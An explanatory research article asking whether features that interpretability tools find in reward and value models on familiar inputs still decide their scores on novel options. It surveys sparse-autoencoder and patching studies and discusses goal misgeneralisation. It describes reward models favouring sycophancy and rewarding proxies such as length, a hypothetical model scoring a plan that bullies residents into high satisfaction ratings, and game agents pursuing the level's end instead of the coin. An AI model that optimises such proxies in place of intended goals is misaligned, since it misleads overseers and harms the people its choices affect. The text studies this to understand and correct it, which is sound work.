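# Do the features a value model relies on in training still decide its verdicts on novel options?

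## What does it mean for a feature to govern a value model's verdict?

A value model is a trained neural network that takes a description of an option and returns a score for how good the option is. The option may be a chess position, a plan, or a chatbot's reply to a question. In programs that play board games, value models estimate future reward from the current position. Companies that build language models (networks that produce text) train a different sort of value model, called a reward model, to score replies to a prompt, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. A value model's verdict is the score it gives an option, or its ranking of two options.

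Researchers can look inside value models and find internal quantities, called features, that seem to drive the score. They mostly study familiar options, which are drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The same features might also predict how the model will judge novel options, which lie outside that distribution. Whether they do is largely a matter for experiment, but it also depends on what "drive" or "govern" means, since people use such words for anything from a correlation to a full causal account.

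### How a reward model learns to score

People find it hard to write a formula for a good reply and fairly easy to say which of two replies they prefer. Developers therefore collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which one a judge chose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item i a hidden strength pᵢ and assumes that a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), turns this into

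P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the model scores the chosen reply 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the model gives the judge's choice a probability of σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because only the gap enters the formula. The loss also doesn't constrain the scores of options that resemble none of the training pairs, so two networks can fit the pairs equally well and still score those options differently.

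The network is usually a modified language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard design, in which developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the final hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, into one score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) compares these scalar reward models with generative ones, including a model that writes a rubric and then judges the reply against it. The algebra below applies only to models that compute their score with a linear last layer.

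### Features and circuits

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for directions in the space of activations instead. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as such a direction. The feature's activation is how far the hidden state extends along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, uses a stricter definition that also requires a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour. The looser definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether the verdict depends on the feature. According to the survey, the idea that networks store concepts as straight directions is an approximation that holds in some settings and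 has known counterexamples.

A circuit is a set of connected components (layers, parts of layers, features) that together carry out one computation. A mechanism claim is a statement about which features and circuits produce a model's verdicts.

Networks appear to hold more features than a hidden state has dimensions. The directions then overlap, and nobody can simply read them off. The common tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

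h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activation on the current input, and c is a constant. The SAE is trained to reconstruct h accurately while keeping most fᵢ at zero.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around an SAE. They trained the SAE on hidden states from the middle of a language model, with a dictionary 16 times as large as the hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers therefore gives 65,536 features, and they allowed at most 192 to be active at once. They then discarded the later layers and put a linear scoring layer directly on the feature activations. To interpret each feature, they had GPT-4o describe what the passages that activated it had in common. GPT-4o labeled feature 58353 "Calculations and programming" and feature 60427 as ethical considerations. Feature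 58353 had a small positive weight in the score.

A feature label is a description that summarises only the passages it was based on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes automatic labels as evidence of association, because a good label predicts when the feature will activate on further text but does not confirm what the feature does in the model. The paper adds that different dictionaries can rebuild the same hidden states about equally well, so the features an SAE finds need not be the only way to decompose the model.

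### From features to a score

The last step of a scalar reward model, its read-out, is

r = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights fixed by training, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Putting the SAE's version of h into this formula gives

r ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·c + b.

Each feature contributes to the score its activation times its alignment with the read-out, w·dᵢ. The alignment is fixed, so a feature's contribution differs between options only when its activation does. This breakdown of the score is approximate because an SAE never reconstructs h perfectly. *IR³* (2026) handles this by adding a training penalty for errors along w, the only errors that can change the score.

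As an example of the calculation, an invented model with two features and no constants scores two replies, A and B, to a request for help with a sum.

| Feature | Alignment | Activation in A | Activation in B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked calculation | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Needless apology | −0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Score | | | | 2.0 | 1.0 |

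Attribution means dividing a score in this way without changing the network. Half of A's lead of 1.0 comes from its calculation and half from B's apologies. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, applies the same algebra to layers instead of features. The final hidden state is the sum of what each layer adds, so the score splits exactly into one term per layer component, plus a term for the input and the constant.

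### Why attribution is not enough

An intervention changes something inside the network to measure the effect on the output. Ablation overwrites an activation with zero or its average, while patching overwrites it with the value it took on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different answers when, for example, either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. Disrupting one then has no effect, but restoring one in a run where both are disrupted recovers the behaviour. Real networks contain such backups, and one study cited in the paper found that they compensated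 for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution.

Attribution and intervention agree at the end of the network. Removing the calculation feature from A's hidden state just before the read-out lowers the score by exactly 2.0, because only a sum remains to be computed. (The match is no longer exact in the many networks that rescale the hidden state just before this point.) Earlier in the network, attribution and intervention can differ, because the layers in between are not linear and later components react to the change. Nadaf therefore treats a component's contribution and the effect of ablating it as different quantities, and measured large gaps between them in two widely used reward models.

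So the definition has to be based on intervention. A feature governs a verdict if changing the feature changes the verdict in the way the claimed mechanism implies.

The final clause of that definition matters because many interventions have some effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a network uses from information that it only represents. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from knowing what it does. In one of their examples, silencing a brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect was poor evidence of what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and to derive from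 it what an intervention should change, where, and what it should leave unchanged.

The claim about the invented model is that each unit of the calculation feature adds 0.5 to a reply's score. If so, removing the feature from A alone should lower A's score to 0, below B's 1.0, and reverse the ranking. Removing it from both should leave A ahead by 0.5. If removing it instead gave every reply a score of −40, the feature would affect the model's scores but would not govern its verdicts in the claimed way.

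A feature can also govern a verdict without making it a good one. For example, a feature that responds only to length can govern how a value model ranks two essays.

### Three kinds of novelty

Options can be novel in different ways. Suppose an estate agent has valued hundreds of homes, all of them small city flats or large country houses. A large city flat would combine a familiar size and a familiar location for the first time. A country house with sixty bedrooms would take a familiar property to an extreme. A houseboat would be a new kind of thing, with properties that none of the earlier homes had, such as a mooring and a hull.

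Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, make the same distinctions for simple images. In their tests, a network might be trained on small hearts and large squares and then have to describe large hearts, or be trained on small and medium objects and then have to describe large ones. They distinguish both cases from earlier work that added new factors, such as blur. Across more than 2,000 trained models, when one property was outside its training range, the models tended to report a value inside that range, while their estimates of the other properties stayed fairly accurate. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, divide mathematics problems in a related way, into harder instances of a known type, new combinations of known skills, and problems that need a new approach.

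The kinds of novelty need separate treatment because a model that handles one may fail on another. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) reports a model of charged particles that scored 0.90 on new mixtures of charges from its training data. It failed when the experimenters flipped the sign of a charge, which put the value outside the training range. A second model, with a separate channel built in for the charge, passed both tests.

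### The inference in steps

A network's weights do not change between a familiar option and a novel one, so in one sense the same function produces both verdicts. But a claim about a mechanism describes only part of that function, and only on the inputs researchers have studied. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results do not show how a model behaves outside the prompts used. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an intervention that changes how often a chatbot refuses shows only that effect under the tested conditions, not that the mechanism will hold up against new kinds of attack. They also graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the method had established.

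Getting from the familiar to the novel therefore takes an argument, which runs as follows.

1. On familiar options, the verdict depends on certain features. This fails if those features merely accompany whatever the model really uses, so that nobody can tell the two apart until an option separates them.
2. On the novel option, those features still compute the same thing. This fails if a feature that tracked politeness in training responds to something else here, an instance of what the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls splintering.
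3. Nothing else contributes to the verdict there. This fails if a circuit that stayed idle on familiar options becomes active and adds a term of its own.
4. So the same features govern the new verdict. Even with every premise true, this fails if the claim has the wrong rule for combining the features and the error was too small to notice in the familiar range.

The argument matters because novel options have no human judgments to check the model's scores against. Developers can test the model on familiar options by holding back some of the recorded pairs and counting how often it agrees with the human judges. Without such judgments, they have to rely on knowledge of how the model produces its scores. If a score depends on features that people would endorse as reasons, there is some ground for trusting it. Developers need such grounds because they use reward models to pick the best of many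 replies and to train language models, and both uses favour whatever scores highest, whether or not anyone has compared replies of that kind.

Researchers can do some checks without labels. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that explanations validated only on the data that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. It proposes testing them under controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. A researcher can alter a feature of a novel option and see whether the score changes as the explanation predicts. This tests whether the feature governs the verdict, but not whether the verdict is right, and it can't be done for options that nobody has described yet.

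## What do familiar inputs reveal about a value model's features?

The inference to novel options assumes that the model's verdicts on familiar ones depend on the features researchers have found. Several studies of reward models, most of them from 2026, give good evidence that particular features affect the score, but much less evidence about how much of a verdict those features account for. Only one of them compared attribution with intervention component by component, and the two methods identified different parts of the network.

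### Two ways to find the important components

In April 2026 Nadaf tried the *reward-lens* library on two open reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork-Reward produces a single score, while ArmoRM combines scores for 19 separate objectives, using weights that depend on the prompt. Both models scored about 695 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a public test set that marks one reply in each pair as better, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

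Nadaf first measured how far through the network the preference takes shape. The method applies the read-out to the hidden state after each layer and records the depth at which the gap between the two replies' scores reaches half its final size. In Skywork-Reward this happened about 90% of the way through for every kind of pair. In ArmoRM the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, with wide variation between pairs. Even when the figure is late, earlier layers may already hold the information in directions that the read-out ignores.

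Attribution also showed a large contribution late in the network. Each layer has two components, an attention block that moves information between positions in the text and an MLP that processes each position separately, for a total of 64. The final MLP was among the ten largest contributors to the score in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

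Nadaf then took one pair of each of these three kinds and patched every component in turn, copying its activations from the run on the worse reply into the run on the better one. If attribution tracked causal importance, the components with the largest contributions would also have the largest patching effects. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree: it is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

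| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Three of the six correlations are significant at the 5% level, and all of those are negative. On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the final MLP contributed 5.60 to the score, more than any other component, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31.

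Nadaf explains the mismatch by backups, which can replace a late component but not the first layers. This can't be the whole explanation for the final MLP, because only a rescaling step and the read-out come after it, and neither can compensate for a change in its output. A simpler possibility is that the final MLP adds about the same amount to both replies' scores. Its output could then be a large part of each score but hardly affect the ranking, and copying it from one reply to the other would change little.

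The average gap between the two replies in Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pairs is 6.4, so the change of 30.31 from patching the first MLP is far more than it takes to turn one reply's score into the other's. Swapping that MLP's output between two different texts probably scrambles the input to every later layer. If so, we can learn little from the effect about how the MLP contributes to the verdict.

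The comparison also rests on only one pair per dimension, or six runs. Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair. Nadaf treats the individual correlations as point estimates. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation was +0.42 but the rank correlation was +0.125, a difference Nadaf attributes to single extreme components. Six runs are enough to show that attribution can't replace intervention, but too few to estimate how large the mismatch usually is.

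Nadaf also shifted the hidden state along six directions meant to represent concepts such as agreement, confidence and hedging. Skywork-Reward's score rose linearly, by about 1.0 per unit of "agreement" and 0.7 per unit of "hedging". Nadaf tested only shifts from −2 to 2, so these "dose-response" lines don't show how the model would score an option that takes a concept to an extreme. The slopes are also almost proportional to each direction's alignment with the read-out, which suggests that the lines may be straight largely because the model's last step is linear.

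The labels on these directions may also be inaccurate. Adding "confidence" raised the score, but so did adding "hedging", its near opposite. Adding "agreement" raised it as well, although Skywork-Reward gave much lower scores to sycophantic replies (those that flatter or defer to the user) when Nadaf tested it on only two pairs of written examples.

### Editing features near the read-out

Zhang and colleagues built their model, SARM, around an SAE. Its scoring layer acts directly on the SAE's features, so attribution and intervention cannot give conflicting results. They first trained the SAE on 50 million sequences of web text, using only the activations at the ends of sentences in the hope of capturing a passage's meaning more than its individual words. Then they froze the SAE's encoder and trained the layers below it, together with the scoring weights, on about 80,000 preference pairs.

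Multiplying a feature's weight wᵢ by a constant c changes a reply's score by

(c − 1) · wᵢ · zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the feature's activation, and leaves the score alone wherever the feature is inactive. Nobody needs an experiment to establish this. What an experiment can show is which replies activate the feature.

Zhang and colleagues selected the feature most closely associated with the better replies in a set of safety pairs and multiplied its weight. They then scored the replies in RewardBench 2. Good replies to safety prompts scored higher, while the distribution of scores for all other replies hardly changed. They plot the scores but don't report the size of the shift. Still, the result is fair evidence that the feature is selective on that benchmark.

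Some of the feature labels fit less well. GPT-4o labelled one feature with a negative weight (−0.000828) as derogatory and offensive, but the passages that activated it include advice to live frugally, move house often and use aliases. The feature labelled as ethical considerations has a positive weight and also activated on a stock closing line that invites further questions, so a chatbot might raise its score by adding such a line without being any more ethical.

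The SAE did not reduce the model's accuracy. A version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the model was using what the SAE had learned.

Ordinary reward models allow a similar edit just before the read-out. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied five of them. To find a direction for length, they took correct answers to school mathematics questions in a concise and a verbose version, and subtracted the average hidden state of the concise ones from that of the verbose ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. They then removed it from every hidden state:

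h′ = h − (p·h)p.

This lowers the score by exactly p's contribution, (p·h)(w·p).

The edit also worked beyond the mathematics answers. On RewardBench 2, removing the direction cut the correlation between a reply's score and its length from 0.611 to 0.067 in an older model built on the DeBERTa language model. Similar edits reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty in all five models and the effect of an answer's position in three. With all the edits combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

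The size and sign of each bias varied between models. The DeBERTa model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that preference, gave them lower scores. A finding about length in one reward model is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same familiar inputs.

Sycophancy was harder to remove this way. Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers a model could rank correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this but also did harm, such as making the models agree less with users who were right. Agreement with the user seems to share its direction with useful information, so an intervention on that direction can't target the bias alone.

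Edits made earlier in the network pass through many more layers before they reach the score. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair had the same words, but one used headings, bold type and other formatting while the other was plain text. They picked the ten SAE features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting and set them to zero. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of replies.

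Most of the candidate formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, which attribution to the last layers would have missed. However, Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9, because their SAEs came from the original language model and reconstructed the reward models' later activations badly. Formatting may well have further effects in the layers they didn't search.

The result of an intervention also depends on what replaces the original activation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets neurons associated with a bias to their median values. This did better on reward-model benchmarks than setting the neurons to zero or copying their values from the other reply.

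### Features in the training data

Some SAE studies work mainly on the preference data, which gives a less direct kind of evidence about the model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, mostly concerned with safety. They fitted an SAE with 16,384 features to activations three-quarters of the way through each model, and gave every feature a contrast score:

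s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C).

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the feature's total activations on chosen and rejected replies, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how closely the top-ranked features related to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

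They then used these 32 features to rank the training pairs, reversed the human choice in the pairs that most strongly favoured safety, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows results for the larger model with 5% of the pairs reversed.

| How they selected the reversed pairs | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| At random | 93.92 | 84.64 |
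| By the gap between the model's two scores | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| By the safety features | 75.14 | 90.50 |

The features clearly identify the data from which a model learns about safety. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest had the opposite effect, raising the safety score to 96.46. But both experiments involve training a new model on different data. A feature could identify relevant pairs very well even if the original model's verdicts did not depend on it.

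The direct evidence on that point is a small test in an appendix. Shi and colleagues took one feature, which responds to refusals and to discouragement of violence, and multiplied its activation by five. This raised the scores of the chosen replies by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The experiment is the right kind and the contrast is large, but it covers only one of 32 features, and Shi and colleagues call it preliminary.

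Human choices can also be studied without opening a reward model at all. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and trained SAEs on the differences between the two embeddings in a pair. They did this separately for seven preference datasets. Each SAE had 32 features, of which about four were active for a given pair. A language model described what each feature responded to, and a regression then estimated its effect on the human choice:

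P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's activation, ℓ is the difference in length, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants.

Movva and colleagues found that a handful of readable features predicted the choices fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over chance and missed whatever accounts for the rest. In one dataset, the annotators had written down their reasons. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

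Some were preferences that few developers would want. In data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, a reply that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the competing reply often contained unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs that activated this feature most strongly. Training a reward model on the corrected data raised its score on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

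In another dataset, replies that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. Hostility to the subject seems an unlikely reason, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might penalise sustainability even in replies to prompts where it matters. They also note that their features correlate with the choices but may not have caused them, though a reward model can learn a correlation just as well as a cause.

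### Crude features or unfamiliar inputs?

An earlier experiment on a preference model (another name for a reward model) led to a dispute about what such findings mean. The model was GPT-J, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, further trained on Anthropic's public dataset of reply pairs, in which one reply was chosen as more helpful or harmless. The experimenters fitted SAEs with about 32,000 features each to six of the model's layers. From roughly 155,000 pairs, they took the 2,000 with the largest gaps in score between the two replies.

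Ablating every feature would have taken a lot of compute, so they first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the network's gradients without carrying it out. They then ablated the 300 shortlisted features one at a time. This second step matters because the estimates can be wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts the largest errors where the output's response to a change is strongly curved, because attribution patching assumes the response is a straight line.

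Many of the influential features looked crude. One responded to the words "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of a chosen reply from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score for repeated text or web addresses. Features for thanks and for telling users they were right raised the score.

The experimenters then wrote their own replies to test these readings. Adding a thank-you and a "no problem" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did conceding that the user was right. A made-up web address scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Ablating the relevant features usually closed only part of the score gap between two replies, so other features or circuits must also have contributed.

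One reader of the results wondered whether the model really was this simple, or whether SAEs could find only the simple part of a more sensible computation. An experimenter replied that the model was probably just weak, with inconsistent training data and trouble telling chosen replies from rejected ones.

Another reader counted some of the phrases in the training data. The counts showed where the model's habits came from, but the reader also found many training pairs in which the same habit would favour the wrong reply. The model may have judged ordinary replies in a more sensible way, and the hand-made replies may have shown only that it handled unfamiliar text badly. The experimenter thought this likely for the thank-you case, since the assistant in the training data had probably never thanked itself.

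This objection seems right about the hand-made replies about Paris, which are novel options in the sense used here. It is weaker against the ablations on real training pairs, where removing a crude feature did change the score. But those pairs had the most extreme gaps and may not represent the rest. The same reader proposed looking at training pairs where an influential feature points the wrong way, to see whether other features correct it. That would test the model's ordinary verdicts much better than the hand-made replies do.

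### What a result on familiar inputs supports

The best-supported claims in this literature are narrow claims about which features a model relies on for the inputs tested. For example, removing the length direction from the DeBERTa model nearly eliminates the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2. A different model, feature, intervention or set of inputs would require a new test.

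The claim that a value model relies on a feature is strongest when attribution correctly predicts the effect of intervening on that feature. Near the read-out, attribution and intervention agree automatically, and their agreement doesn't show what makes the feature activate. Agreement earlier in the network would be more informative, but *SAFER*'s main test there covers only one feature and 40 pairs, and in Nadaf's six runs the two mostly disagreed.

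Even perfect agreement would cover only the features that varied in the tests. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences annotators express from those a dataset can measure. If both replies in every pair are equally secular, the annotators' choices can't show whether they prefer secular replies. A reward model trained on those pairs may still score replies differently depending on how secular they are, and tests on similar pairs would not reveal how.

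## What happens when features that went together in training come apart?

If two features always occur together in the training data, the data don't determine which of them should count. A value model can badly misjudge an option that has one feature without the other, even though only the combination is new.

### Satisfaction and wellbeing

Suppose a value model scores plans for running a care home. Its hidden state represents two features of each plan, the satisfaction that residents will report (s) and their actual wellbeing (w), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers want the score to equal w. In every plan in the training data, s and w happen to be equal. The read-out is

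r = a·s + b·w,

which for these plans is just (a + b)·w. Any weights with a + b = 1 therefore fit the data perfectly, including a model that uses only the reports (a = 1) and a model that uses only wellbeing (a = 0).

A plan in which the staff bully residents into giving top marks has s = 1 and w = 0, so its score is a. If neither weight is negative, a can be anything from 0 to 1, and the developers would want it to be 0. More plans like the old ones wouldn't narrow the range, because s and w would be equal in those too.

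Training still has to arrive at some weights, and the result depends on how strongly the network encodes each feature. Suppose the hidden state contains the numbers 3s and w. With read-out weights u₁ and u₂, the score is 3u₁s + u₂w, and the model fits whenever 3u₁ + u₂ = 1. If the weights start at zero, each training step changes them in proportion to the hidden state, which for familiar plans always points in the direction (3, 1). So u₁ stays three times as large as u₂, and the weights end at 0.3 and 0.1. (Of all the weights that fit, these also have the smallest sum of squares.) In terms of the original features, the model is

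r = 0.9·s + 0.1·w,

and the bullying plan scores 0.9. The stronger encoding counts twice, once in the hidden state and again in the weight that training gives it. If the network encoded satisfaction k times as strongly as wellbeing, a would be k² / (k² + 1), or 0.99 for k = 10.

The Bradley-Terry loss gives the same 9 to 1 ratio, because the difference between two familiar hidden states also points along (3, 1), although that loss doesn't fix the overall scale. A real network learns its features and read-out together, so this calculation is only a guide to what might happen in one.

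No test of the model's behaviour on familiar plans could distinguish a = 0.9 from a = 0.1, but anyone who reads the weights can predict the bullying plan's score exactly. Intervening on the features also works. Setting the satisfaction feature to zero in a familiar plan with s = w = 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.1, which shows that a = 0.9. This is some encouragement for people who hope to predict novel verdicts from a model's internals.

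A sceptic can reply that the researcher also has to know which feature is which. Both features activate on the same familiar plans, so a researcher who labels them from those plans could just as easily call the stronger one "wellbeing", and the model would then look fine. To label them correctly, the researcher needs at least one input on which they differ, and won't think to write one without first realising that satisfaction and wellbeing might diverge.

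The encouraging part of the example also assumes that the network represents the two features separately. It might instead have a single merged feature, m, that equals both s and w on every familiar plan. The read-out would then have only one weight, and the researcher couldn't use it to predict the verdict on the bullying plan. That verdict depends on whether the earlier layers compute m from descriptions of survey results or of people's lives, so the researcher would have to trace m back through the network.

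### Can feature-finding methods separate concepts that co-occur?

The tools for finding features may fail to separate two features even if the network does. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with about 382,000 generated sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They varied how often pairs of concepts occurred together, for example by including more sentences that were both positive and about science. They then fitted several kinds of SAE to the activations of two small language models and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to detect a concept from labelled examples.

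For each concept, the study looked for the single feature or probe that tracked it best on separate test sentences. Probes did well and held steady until the correlation between the two concepts passed about 0.5, then got worse, but they still beat the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) up to a correlation of 0.9. The SAEs mostly spread a concept over several features, and recovering it fully usually took about ten. One SAE variant, which trains on the differences between pairs of inputs, held steady even when the two concepts always occurred together.

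That last result depends on an extra assumption, roughly that few concepts change between the two inputs in a pair. Mueller and colleagues point out that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without some assumption, but that a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough in principle.

The results of interventions were less favourable. Raising the activation of the best feature for one concept also changed other concepts. The average ratio of the effect on the intended concept to the total effect on unrelated concepts was between 0.25 and 0.84 for the SAEs in the main comparison, so the side effects together usually outweighed the intended effect. Side effects occurred even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the SAE's data. In the care home model, trying to remove satisfaction alone might therefore also disturb wellbeing, which would make the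 drop in score hard to interpret.

The experiment varied only the data for the SAEs and probes. The language models had already learned from ordinary text, where plenty of positive sentences have nothing to do with science. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a network would form separate features for two concepts that always appeared together in its own training. Reward models may have separate features for being satisfied and doing well, since developers build them from language models trained on text about satisfied people who were doing badly. Further training on preferences could still leave one of those features unused.

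### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this problem use video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something that training did not reward.

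The reward was correct in every training level, but the agent failed because reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same thing in training. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, just as a few plans with unequal s and w would narrow down the weights in the care home model. The failure can also occur when the correlation is imperfect. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

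These agents have two parts that share a network. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates future reward from the current position, which makes the critic a value model. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic's estimates also depended on something that had merely accompanied the coin in training.

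But the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. A correct account of how a value model works may therefore fail to predict how an agent that learned from it behaves, even when the two share most of their layers.

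Someone might have foreseen this by looking inside the critic. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already developed a suitable method for CoinRun. They attributed a value function's output to the activations in a hidden layer and grouped those activations into a small number of features, which turned out to detect objects in the game. Their interface showed which objects raised the value estimate and which lowered it.

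Experimenters later tried such tools on an agent that ran past the coin. They used the altered levels both to choose the important directions in the network and to compute the attributions. A commenter asked what would happen if they chose the directions using ordinary levels instead. Only that version would test the inference from familiar to novel options. The commenter also noticed that the altered levels came from a different edition of the game with slightly different graphics, so they were more novel than the experimenters had realised.

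In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked more closely inside one of the maze agents, though they studied its policy (the part that chooses moves) and not its critic. The agent had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner, it did not consistently take either path. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

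About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a high value could also draw the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any of these edits, which suggests that the network had cheese-tracking circuits the researchers hadn't found.

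This agent, then, had not merged the cheese and the corner into one feature, and information about the cheese affected its moves. But a fixed pair of weights like 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't fit the agent's choices very well, because the influence of the cheese depended on how close it was. A researcher who measured that influence only in the familiar top right corner could easily get it wrong for the rest of the maze.

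### Predicting which feature wins

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. One agent isn't enough to show whether such outcomes follow a pattern, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents and tried to predict what each would do.

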